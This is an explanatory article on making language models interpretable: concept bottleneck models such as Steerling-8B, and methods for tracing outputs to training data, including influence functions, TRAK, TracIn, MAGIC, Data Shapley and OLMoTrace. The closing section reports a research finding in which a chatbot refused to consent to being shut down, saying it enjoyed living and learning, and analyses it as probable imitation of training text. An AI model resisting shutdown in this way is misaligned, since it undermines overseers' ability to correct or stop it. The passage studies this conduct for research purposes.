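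*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older distinction. It sorts methods for explaining AI analyses of tissue samples along three axes, one of which is stage. It describes stage as when the explanation is produced, but it separates "intrinsic" from "post hoc" methods by whether the explanation is part of the model's own computation. This criterion is close to Sokol and Vogt's question about sources.

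### Three questions in one word

For a generative model, it helps to ask separately when someone has to prepare for an explanation, when the explanation is computed, and at which stage the causes it describes had their effect. Schneider's foundational sources mostly concern the last question. The answers differ considerably across four methods.

| Method | Preparation | Computation | Causes described |
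|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | By the end of training: the developer keeps the weights and the training data | After the output | Training |
| Chain of thought | In the prompt, or in training if the model is to reason without being asked | During generation, before the final answer | Generation, if the written reasoning is faithful |
| Retrieval with citations | Before the answer: someone assembles the documents and the search software | During generation, or in a separate check afterwards | The prompt, if the model really used the cited document |
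| Concept bottleneck | Before training: the developer labels data and designs the network | During generation, as part of the model's calculation | The last steps of generation |

A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a model to express its input in terms of human concepts before making a prediction. Most researchers would call concept bottlenecks ante-hoc and influence functions post-hoc. However, influence functions describe what happened in training, perhaps months before the answer, while concept bottlenecks describe what happened as the model was answering. "Ante-hoc" therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is about an earlier stage.

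Chain of thought doesn't fit the two-part scheme well. The reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model generates the answer, so it isn't produced by an external explainer after the answer is finished. But it also needs no special architecture, so it isn't ante-hoc in the usual sense. Citations raise a different problem, because the model may not have used the document it cites.

The preparation column matters most in practice, because missing preparation can't be made up later. A user can ask for a chain of thought at any time, but a developer who has deleted the training data cannot compute influence functions for it, and one who wants a concept bottleneck has to decide before paying to train the model.

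### A model built to be explained

Steerling-8B is the most ambitious attempt so far to make that decision early for a language model. Guide Labs released the model's weights in February 2026 and promised in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that any output could be traced to the prompt, to human concepts and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that post-hoc methods look for structure that ordinary training isn't designed to produce. For example, a probe may detect information about a concept in a network's activations even though the network never uses that information.

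Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification. Such a model first estimates how strongly each concept is present and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. No list could cover every concept a language model needs to generate text, so Steerling also learns concepts outside its list, as did earlier generative models by Ismail and colleagues.

To label the training text with named concepts, Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one, which gave about 500 million tags. They grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text. To check that the names made sense, they showed people words typical of a concept and asked them to rate candidate names from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, while names written by other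 people averaged 3.50. This result is encouraging, although it comes from only 34 concepts and eight raters.

Steerling is a diffusion model for text. For each blank that it fills in, the main network produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. An ordinary model would convert *h* directly into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, meaning a raw score that the software then turns into a probability. Steerling first writes *h* as a sum:

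*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is the part that comes from named concepts, *u* the part from about 100,000 discovered concepts, and *ε* the residual, which is whatever remains. Every concept has its own vector, and the model multiplies that vector by an activation between 0 and 1. The final step is linear, so the logit for a word *y* splits in the same way, where *W_y* is the vector for that word:

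logit(*y*) = *k*·*W_y* + *u*·*W_y* + *ε*·*W_y*

The first two terms split further into a contribution from each concept. After a later phase of training, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one prediction. The following invented numbers show what an explanation of the museum error could look like.

| Contribution (illustrative) | "six" | "five" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
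| Named concept: opening hours | 2.1 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Named concept: evening events | 1.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| One discovered concept | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| All other concepts | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Logit | 5.2 | 3.3 | +1.9 |

If "evening events" has an activation of 0.5 and its vector scores 2.8 against the word "six", it contributes 1.4 to that word's logit. A logit difference of 1.9 makes "six" about 6.7 times as probable as "five", and "evening events" accounts for most of that difference.

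The sum is exact, partly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The columns would still add up if someone shuffled the names of all the concepts, so an exact sum doesn't show that the names are right. It also doesn't show why "evening events" was active, which was determined earlier in the network. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

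The split would also be useless if outputs came mostly from the residual. Guide Labs reported that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token came from concepts, and Madsen and colleagues later measured 87.6 per cent for the base model. Both figures combine named and discovered concepts, so they don't measure how much of an output a person could explain in familiar terms. Guide Labs also found that removing the residual from the trained model had little effect on several benchmarks. However, when Madsen and colleagues tried training without any residual, performance fell enough that they kept the residual.

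### Tracing the prompt and the training data

Steerling scores the words of the prompt using Integrated Gradients with a mask as the baseline. Zeros or padding are more common baselines, but an ordinary language model has never learned to treat them as missing information, so its output for them may be meaningless. Steerling was trained on text with masked words throughout, so it does treat a mask as missing information. Madsen and colleagues also masked words in users' messages during instruction tuning so that the model would continue to treat masks this way.

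This is an advantage over arbitrary baselines, and an example of how preparation in training can improve an explanation computed much later. However, the model was trained on masks and actual words, not on the blends of the two that Integrated Gradients uses as intermediate steps.

The training-data explanation is much weaker. Madsen and colleagues stored a numerical summary, or embedding, of each of about 11 billion passages of training text. To explain a passage that Steerling has written, the software converts the model's internal representation into the same form and looks up the most similar stored passages. In a test with 1,000 passages taken from the index, the search returned the right passage among its top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the search works, but it is not evidence that the passages it finds affected what Steerling wrote.

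Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the method a scalable proxy for influence and not a faithful or causal account. Guide Labs had been less careful in its announcement, which referred to the training data that "drove the output". According to the paper, similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed when the same encoder serves both retrieval and prediction. But the stored embeddings come from a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and a small trained network translates between the two. In Sokol and Vogt's terms, the concept sum takes its information from the model, while the training-data lookup takes much of its information from outside. Calling Steerling as a whole "ante-hoc" or "inherently interpretable" hides that difference.

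### What it cost

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. The first phase took 320 A100 processors about 21 days. That is little computation for a language model, and the comparison with other models of similar size has to account for it, since they all used 2 to 16 times as much.

| Base model | Average on seven benchmarks |
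|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Madsen and colleagues say Steerling is within about 10 per cent of its peers on average. This is roughly right when it is compared with the average of the six other models, but the best of them scores nearly 16 points higher. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, while LLaMA3 8B averaged 55.4. None of the models compared is close to the leading models of 2026.

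The table can't separate performance lost to explainability from performance lost to a smaller training budget. To separate them, Madsen and colleagues trained matched families of smaller models with and without the concept module. They found that the module shifts the relationship between performance and computation by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with model size. The module's share of the parameters also shrinks, from about 89 per cent in a model of 10 million parameters to 4 per cent in Steerling. On this evidence, I expect the performance loss at larger scales to be modest, but nobody has trained an otherwise identical model of Steerling's size without the module to check.

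### Can a labelled concept carry something else?

The most serious objection to this design is that a concept's activation may carry information that its name doesn't cover. Training rewards Steerling for predicting words, and an activation can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the activation of "opening hours" settled at 0.9 in texts about places that close late and 0.6 in texts about places that close early. The activation would then carry information about the closing time, but the explanation would include only the topic. Researchers call this concept leakage. The contributions would still add up, and changing the activation would still have the predicted effect, but a reader would misunderstand the concept's role.

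Leakage is well documented in smaller models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), researchers found in 2021 that learning the concepts and the task together caused significant leakage, even when they had removed the correlations between concepts. Steerling also learns them together. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each activation to 0 or 1 so that there is less room for extra information, but Steerling keeps the graded values.

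To address this problem, Madsen and colleagues train the activations to match the concept labels. But each label covers a whole passage, and the training target is met as soon as the concept appears at any one masked word. This leaves the activations at the other words only loosely constrained. Three further measures are meant to control how the activations represent the concepts.

**Teacher forcing** is the measure aimed most directly at leakage. For part of the training, the software replaces the model's estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels. Any extra information encoded in those estimates is discarded, so training does not reward encoding it. Madsen and colleagues replaced the estimates every time at the start and half the time by the end of the first phase. They reduced this to zero in the second phase and left teacher forcing off during instruction tuning. This was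 reasonable because no labels are available when the model is in use, but it removed the protection during the last part of training, when the model was most strongly rewarded for using its own estimates in any way that helped.

**The independence loss** penalises overlap between the named concepts and the rest of the representation. This stops the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones, which is a different problem from a named concept that carries too much. It also detects only linear relationships. The measured overlap fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second phase of training and then rose to 2.863 after instruction tuning. (The paper's text calls the last change a decrease, but its figures show an increase, and it correctly concludes that there is more overlap.)

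**Residual dropout** removes the residual at random during training, so that the model can't depend on it. Madsen and colleagues raised the rate from 10 to 30 per cent. This makes it harder for the model to bypass its concepts, but it may even make leakage worse, because the model may use the named concepts to carry information that it can no longer send through the residual.

None of the four measures of interpretability that Madsen and colleagues track would reveal leakage. They cover whether the model detects the right concepts, whether named and discovered concepts overlap, how much of each prediction comes from concepts, and whether the words a concept makes more likely match its name. Steering experiments, which strengthen a chosen concept to see whether the text changes, provide better evidence that the concepts affect the output. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the chosen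 concept averaged 1.247 in the base model, compared with 0.033 for an earlier version without steering. But a concept that affects the output as its name suggests can still carry other information.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage more directly, by comparing how much a model's estimate of a concept reveals about the final label with how much the concept's true value reveals. A standard concept bottleneck model for images had a leakage of 0.052, and a probabilistic version 0.108. A third design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the label from the image and hardly needed its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only for a model that uses its concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also tests directly, but for surplus accuracy, which occurs when a model predicts the label better from its own concept estimates than the best possible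 predictor could from the true concepts.

A similar test could be run on Steerling by supplying the correct labels when the model is in use and checking whether its predictions get worse. If they did, the model's own estimates must have contained information that the labels did not. Some of that information might be harmless, such as which word in a passage expresses the concept, so the test would work best with labels for individual words. Madsen and colleagues already have about 400 million tokens labelled this way, which they used to train the model to respond to steering.

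*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a reason not to expect a perfect score. Restricting a model to its concepts can badly reduce its accuracy, and 33,000 named concepts are unlikely to cover everything that matters in a text. Readers of an explanation would benefit from knowing how much each named concept leaks, so that they could rely on "opening hours" and be wary of "evening events".

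## How is an output traced back to training examples?

Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to an output. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which means retraining the model without one example and comparing it with the original. Most attribution methods try to estimate the result of this test without retraining. Others measure something easier, such as how closely the example resembles the output.

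### Why nobody retrains

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text. Computing leave-one-out scores for all those passages would take 365 million more training runs, each nearly as long as the first. The leading models are much larger.

Even a single retraining would be hard to interpret, because training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore produce slightly different models, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of one page. One remedy is to average over many runs. Another is to replay the original run with the same batches in the same order, leaving the page out only at the step where it appeared. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*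 (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of this kind of replay as the true value that its estimates should match.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed short training runs 50 times for each of three models, leaving out a different passage each time. Each run had only 16 updates, but they had to turn off randomness and use high-precision arithmetic to detect the small changes in loss.

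### The influence function

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation below follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

Let *L*(*z*, *θ*) be the loss on example *z* when the parameters are *θ*, and let *J*(*θ*) be the average loss over all *N* training examples. Suppose training has found *θ*\*, the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now give one example, *z*, a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises

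*J*(*θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*)

Setting *ε* to 1/*N* has the same effect as adding a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/*N* removes the example. The aim is to find how the best parameters change as *ε* moves away from zero.

1. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so ∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient.
2. When *ε* changes, *θ* has to move to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating with respect to *ε*, and then setting *ε* to zero, gives *H* (d*θ*/d*ε*) + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*) = 0.
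3. Solving for the movement gives d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*).
4. Let *f*(*θ*) be the number that describes the output. By the chain rule, d*f*/d*ε* = −∇*f*(*θ*\*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*). The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
5. Multiplying by −1/*N* gives the estimated change in *f* when the example is removed.

*H* is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of *J*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope for parameter *i* changes as parameter *j* moves. The Hessian therefore describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same push from an example moves the best parameters a hundredth as far in the sharper direction.

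Someone also has to choose *f*. Grosse and colleagues use the logarithm of the output's probability given the prompt. A developer who wants to know why the model wrote "six" and not "five" in the summary could instead use the log-probability of "six" minus that of "five". Web pages can rank differently under the two choices. A page that makes every hour more likely after the words "The museum closes at" raises the log-probability of "six" but may leave the difference unchanged.

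Developers can also trace a general behaviour, rather than one fixed sentence, back to training examples. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe how in *Bergson*, a paper about their open-source library for data attribution. The developer generates several answers to a prompt, has another model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and weights the gradients by those scores.

### A worked example with one parameter

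Consider a model that always predicts the same number, *θ*. Its training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss for a value *y* is ½(*y* − *θ*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the model predicts 4. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so *H* = 1.

For the value 10, the gradient of the loss is *θ* − 10 = −6, so d*θ*/d*ε* is 6. Removing the 10 means setting *ε* to −¼, so the estimated change is −1.5 and the estimated prediction is 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a prediction of 2.

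For a query with a true value of 1, the loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5 and its gradient is 4 − 1 = 3. The influence of the 10 on this loss is 3 × 6 = 18, and multiplying by −¼ gives an estimated change of −4.5. After retraining, the loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5, so the true change is −4.

| | With the 10 | Without it, estimated | Without it, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Loss on the query | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

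The estimated prediction is wrong because the influence function approximates a curve with a straight line. The exact prediction for any weight *ε* is (4 + 10*ε*)/(1 + *ε*), and the influence function uses only the slope of this curve at *ε* = 0. Removing the 10 also reduces the curvature of the loss, so the prediction moves further than the straight-line estimate.

The estimated loss has a second error, because the influence function also treats the loss as a straight line. When the prediction is near 4, lowering it by one unit reduces the loss by about 3 units, but the reduction shrinks as the prediction approaches 1. This error overstates the change in loss, while the error in the prediction understates it, so the two partly cancel and −4.5 is fairly close to −4.

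More data reduces the error in the prediction. For a mean of *N* values, the true movement is *N*/(*N* − 1) times the estimate, which makes it a third larger than the estimate for four values and almost equal to it for a million. Neural networks have other problems that more data does not fix.

The sign of a score depends on what *f* measures. In this example *f* is a loss, so a score of 18 means extra weight on the 10 makes the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example. Under that convention, an old web page that made "six" more likely has a positive score.

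### Scaling the calculation to language models

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. But a large neural network can fit its training data equally well with many different sets of parameters, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. Without damping, a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 would multiply a gradient by 10,000. A damping constant of 0.01 reduces that factor to about 99.

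With these repairs, the influence function now approximates the effect of training the finished model slightly more or less on the example, with a penalty for moving its parameters or outputs far from their current values. A full retraining could produce a quite different model.

The next obstacle is the Hessian's size. It has one row and one column for each parameter, so for Llama 3.1 405B it would have about 1.6 × 10²³ entries. Earlier researchers avoided building the matrix by approximating its effect on one gradient at a time. This often took thousands of repetitions, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

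Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats the network's layers as independent and gives each its own smaller matrix. It then approximates each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the two small ones have a million each. Finally, the eigenvalue correction makes the approximation more accurate by measuring the curvature again along each direction the small matrices define.

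Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. They also studied pretrained models, so their scores leave out the effects of fine-tuning.

Even with a cheap approximation to the Hessian, someone has to compute a gradient for every training passage. For a whole pretraining corpus this costs about as much as pretraining itself, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every output. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the cost:

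- **Filtering** selects the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the output and computes gradients only for those. This is cheap, but it misses any passage that influenced the output without sharing its vocabulary.
- **Query batching** goes through a large unfiltered sample once and scores every passage against many outputs at the same time. The gradients for all those outputs have to fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed them, with almost no effect on the scores.

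They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some passages that were more influential than the ones they found.

Researchers can divide the scores among the layers of the network and the tokens of a training passage. The score for predicting a token is assigned to the token before it, so readers have to interpret token scores carefully. In a passage about the first president of the United States, "President" has a high score because the model was learning to predict "George" after it. Grosse and colleagues say they learned little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative.

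### Storing compressed gradients

Query batching suits outputs collected in advance, but each later output needs another pass through the training data. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) and TrackStar (Chang et al.), which builds partly on TRAK, instead compress the training gradients so that a developer can compute them once and reuse them for any output.

Both methods use random projection, which multiplies a gradient by a fixed table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. If the list isn't too short, the dot product of two compressed gradients stays close to that of the originals. TrackStar reduces the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients for 365 million passages take up about 48 terabytes.

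TrackStar prepares each gradient in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded, so that a few very large entries don't dominate.
3. Compress the result by random projection.
4. Correct it with an approximate Hessian calculated from the compressed gradients.
5. Scale it to a length of 1.

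The score is the dot product of the prepared gradients for the passage and the output. The usual version of TRAK does not divide the gradient entries by their typical size or scale the gradients to a common length. It also takes the gradient of the margin between the correct answer and the alternatives, rather than of the loss.

Chang and colleagues also adjusted the Hessian correction in TrackStar to give less weight to gradient directions that many prompts share. They did this because their prompts had fixed wording, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and the top passages for such a prompt tended to resemble that wording.

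Scaling every gradient to a length of 1 stops a few unusual passages from appearing at the top of every list. But the score then becomes a number between −1 and 1 instead of an estimated change in loss. The developer can use it to rank web pages by their influence on "six", but not to estimate how much less likely "six" would be without the top page.

### Following the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model, although an example may have had its main effect much earlier in training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses gradients from the training run. A training step on an example moves the parameters against that example's gradient, so the loss on a query falls by about the learning rate (the step size) times the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. TracIn adds up these products over the run, usually at a few saved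 checkpoints, and does not use a Hessian.

In the model that predicts a mean, training on the value 10 helps the query early in training and harms it later, but the influence function reflects only the later effect. Suppose the model starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient is −10 for the value 10 and −1 for the query, whose true value is 1. Both values are above the current prediction, so a step on the 10 lowers the query's loss by about 0.1. By the time the model predicts 4, the gradients are −6 and 3, and a step on the 10 raises the query's loss by about 0.18.

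TracIn counts the immediate effect of each training step but not how later steps change that effect. In this model, each later step on the full data shrinks the effect by 1 per cent, so only about 37 per cent is left after 100 steps. More elaborate methods, called unrolling methods, follow the effect to the end of training. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC runs the training and then works backwards through it to calculate the exact effect of a small change in any example's weight.

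Working backwards requires the model's state at every step. Saving every state would take too much space, so MAGIC saves some and recomputes the rest. In a version by Quirke and colleagues, the number of saved states grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100 saved states.

Many of these methods assume that training uses plain gradient descent, but language models are nearly always trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the step for each parameter. Removing an example therefore affects later steps through both the averages and the parameters. Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to account for this, and they identify the mismatch between optimisers as a major source of error in the older methods.

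The main practical limit is access to pretraining checkpoints, which the developers of Llama and Qwen have not released alongside the final weights. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can therefore use MAGIC and SOURCE on such models only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

### Examples that matter together

The effect of a whole website can differ from the sum of its pages' scores. In the model that predicts a mean, removing the 10 lowers the prediction by 2 and removing the 3 raises it by 0.33. Those changes add up to −1.67, but removing both values lowers the prediction by 2.5.

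Duplicates cause a more serious problem. Suppose the training data contains two copies of a page that gives the closing time as six. Either copy alone raises the probability of "six" from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second copy adds nothing. Removing one copy has no effect, so both copies get a leave-one-out score of zero, although together they cause the whole increase.

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, avoids this problem by giving each example its Shapley value. In this case, each copy adds 0.4 if the other is absent and nothing if the other is present, so each scores 0.2 and the scores add up to the actual increase. Researchers have to approximate these values for realistic amounts of data. In-Run Data Shapley, for example, divides the credit within a single training run.

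Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, also use groups of examples. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for the same input. They then fit a linear equation that predicts this output from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. Researchers can reuse the trained models to explain other outputs by fitting a new equation for each.

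Datamodels have the advantage of using the results of actual training runs. But the equation has one coefficient for every training example, and estimating them all takes far too many runs to be practical for a large language model. According to Zhang and colleagues, TRAK estimates the same coefficients with less computation by transforming the problem into a simpler one.

### Training on the output

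If *f* is the loss on the output, swapping the output and the training example doesn't change the result of the influence formula. One could therefore reverse the experiment by training the model on its own output and measuring how the loss on the training examples changes. Ko and colleagues named this idea the mirrored influence hypothesis in 2024.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole generated passages. The method trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. Parameters that matter more to the rest of the training data get smaller updates, so that the copies don't lose everything else they learned. The method then measures the loss of both copies on every training passage, and gives a passage a higher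 score the more the two losses differ.

In the museum case, one copy would become more likely to write the summary with "six" in it, and the other less likely. An old page about opening hours would score highly if its loss differed sharply between the two copies. Because the score is the absolute size of the difference, a page that made "six" less likely could score as highly as one that made it more likely.

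This method calculates a loss for each training passage instead of a gradient, which takes less computation. But tracing each output requires training two new copies of the model and going through all the training data twice. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. They tested the method on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. The literary model let them look for passages that influenced an output's style as well as its facts.

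### Searching for similar text

A developer can also search the training data for text that resembles the output. This takes much less computation, but it doesn't show whether the text affected the model. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" only for finding passages that support a stated fact, and "influence" for finding passages that affected the model. The old page about the museum might support the fact, have affected the model, or both.

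**Exact matching** is the basis of OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own models. The institute builds an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. This order lets the software find any phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index it still has to search, which takes a little over 40 comparisons for five trillion positions.

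OLMoTrace uses the index to find the longest stretches of an output that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the more distinctive ones, since phrases like "one of the most" are very common, and retrieves documents that contain them. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. The process takes seconds. If the summary contains "The museum closes at six", the user might see several pages with exactly those words. That proves the phrase was in the training data, but the model might have written it even without those pages. A page with "Doors shut at 18:00" might have influenced the output more, and exact matching would miss it.

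**Word-based ranking** is more flexible because it can find passages that use the output's words in a different order. BM25, a standard method in search engines, ranks passages by how many words they share with the output and gives more weight to rare words.

**Embedding similarity**, which Steerling-8B's training-data lookup also relies on, can find passages with a similar meaning but different words.

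These searches don't depend on how the model processed the training data. If two different models were trained on the same corpus and produced the same sentence, BM25 would return the same passages for both. The searches are still useful for checking whether a model copied a text or whether a claim has any support in the training data, and they can find candidate examples for a method that requires more compute.

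### Testing an example in the prompt

In-context probing estimates the value of a training example by putting it in the prompt. The researcher measures the probability of the desired answer to a question, adds the example before the question, and measures it again. If the probability rises, the example gets a positive score. The method requires access to the probabilities, but not gradients or retraining.

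These scores are mainly used to choose data for fine-tuning. Jiao and colleagues argued in 2024 that they can approximate the scores from influence functions, based on the theory that a language model adapts to examples in its prompt in a way that resembles a training step. The theory makes the method plausible for examples that demonstrate a task, but the method is less convincing for explaining where a particular fact came from.

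If the developer puts the old page in the prompt, the chatbot will probably become more likely to write "six", but the same would happen with a page written yesterday, which cannot have been in the training data. Conversely, if the model learned a fact thoroughly from a page during training, that page may add little when the model reads it again. In-context probing therefore measures what an example could contribute to the finished model rather than what it contributed during training.

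### What changes for image generators

The probability of an image is hard to calculate for a diffusion model, so researchers usually substitute the error the model makes when it removes noise from the image. This error varies with the amount of noise, so they average it over several noise levels, each of which requires more computation. D-TRAK adapts TRAK to diffusion models, while the Diffusion Attribution Score compares the noise that models predict with and without the influence of an example. Other researchers work in reverse, making the model "forget" a generated image and checking which training images it then handles worse. Similarity methods compare pixels or embeddings. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) combines embeddings with a database of facts about artists, such as who taught whom, and gives a higher score to paintings with unusual features. It uses the training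 images but not the generator's weights, so it can suggest which paintings are likely sources but doesn't test whether they affected the model.

### Access and cost

Quirke and colleagues advise people to choose the method closest to full unrolling that their computing resources allow. Running times differ greatly even for small models. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on one B200 processor, using GPT-2 and only 512 short training passages. Scoring 64 outputs took 17 seconds with their own version of EK-FAC and 34 seconds with TrackStar, but 14 minutes with SOURCE and 21 minutes with MAGIC. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, SOURCE took nearly eight hours and MAGIC ran out of memory. The researchers were comparing their own library with a competing one, but that doesn't explain such a large gap between the types of method.

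Approximate methods now run on much larger models. Liu and colleagues used EK-FAC with compressed gradients on a model with 110 billion parameters, running on four H200 processors. They processed 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second, compared with 84 for a model of about 7 billion parameters. At those speeds, searching 160 billion tokens would take about 43 days for the smaller model and 21 months for the larger one. A long search would probably be somewhat faster per passage, because the measured time includes setup and covers only 512 passages. A company could also use many more processors, but searching trillions of tokens would still be a major expense.

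A developer can reduce the computation needed by fine-tuning a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and calculating influence only through those. This can trace the effects of fine-tuning data, but it cannot identify the pretraining page from which the model learned a fact, such as that museums close at six.

| Method | What it measures | Access required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Effect of leaving out one example | Training data and the full training process | One training run per example |
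| Data Shapley | Average contribution across different sets of examples | Training data and the full training process | 2ⁿ training runs for *n* examples, if exact |
| Datamodels | How well an example's presence predicts the output | Training data and the full training process | Many training runs, reusable for other outputs |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Estimated effect of a small change in an example's weight, near the finished model | Weights and training data | One curvature calculation per model, then a gradient for each passage searched; tested with 110 billion parameters on 512 passages |
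| TRAK and TrackStar | Similarity of corrected, compressed gradients | Weights and training data; TrackStar also uses the optimiser's records | One pass to compute gradients, then reusable storage; TrackStar tested with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens |
| TracIn | Sum of an example's immediate effects during training | Checkpoints, learning rates and training data | Gradients for each passage at each checkpoint |
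| SOURCE, MAGIC and AdamW-influence | Effect of an example, followed to the end of training | Training data and checkpoints, or control of the training run | High; MAGIC ran out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters on one B200 |
| Inverse method | Change in loss on training passages after training on the output | Weights and training data | Two short training runs and two passes through the data per output |
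| OLMoTrace | Word-for-word overlap with the output | Training data | One large index, then seconds per output |
| BM25 and embedding similarity | Shared words or similar meaning | Training data | One index, then a fast search |
| In-context probing | Effect of an example when placed in the prompt | Candidate examples and the model's output probabilities | One run of the model per example and question, plus one without the example |

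## What has tracing outputs to training data revealed?

Researchers have traced outputs to training data to find out where a model got a fact, a skill, a character trait or a style. They can sometimes trace a fact or quotation to pages that contain it. Tracing a skill usually leads to many documents, each of which had only a small effect.

### The first large study

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four of Anthropic's research models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They studied 29 pairs of prompts and answers, and usually searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text, or about 5 billion tokens. The models are now old and small, so the findings are mainly of historical interest, but much of the later work builds on them.

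The main finding was that influential passages became more abstract as models grew. In one answer, a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared little with this answer except words such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is sorry that the crew has to leave, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. When the answer was a plan for making paperclips, one influential passage for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated over and over. For the largest model, nearly all the top passages came from articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

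Grosse and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was probably imitating characters and ideas from its training data, not planning for its own survival. They call this weak evidence, because an ability to plan could come from so many passages that none would stand out. The chatbot was also larger than the model they studied, and it had been fine-tuned. The scores therefore help explain how such an answer became possible after pretraining, but not why the chatbot gave it.

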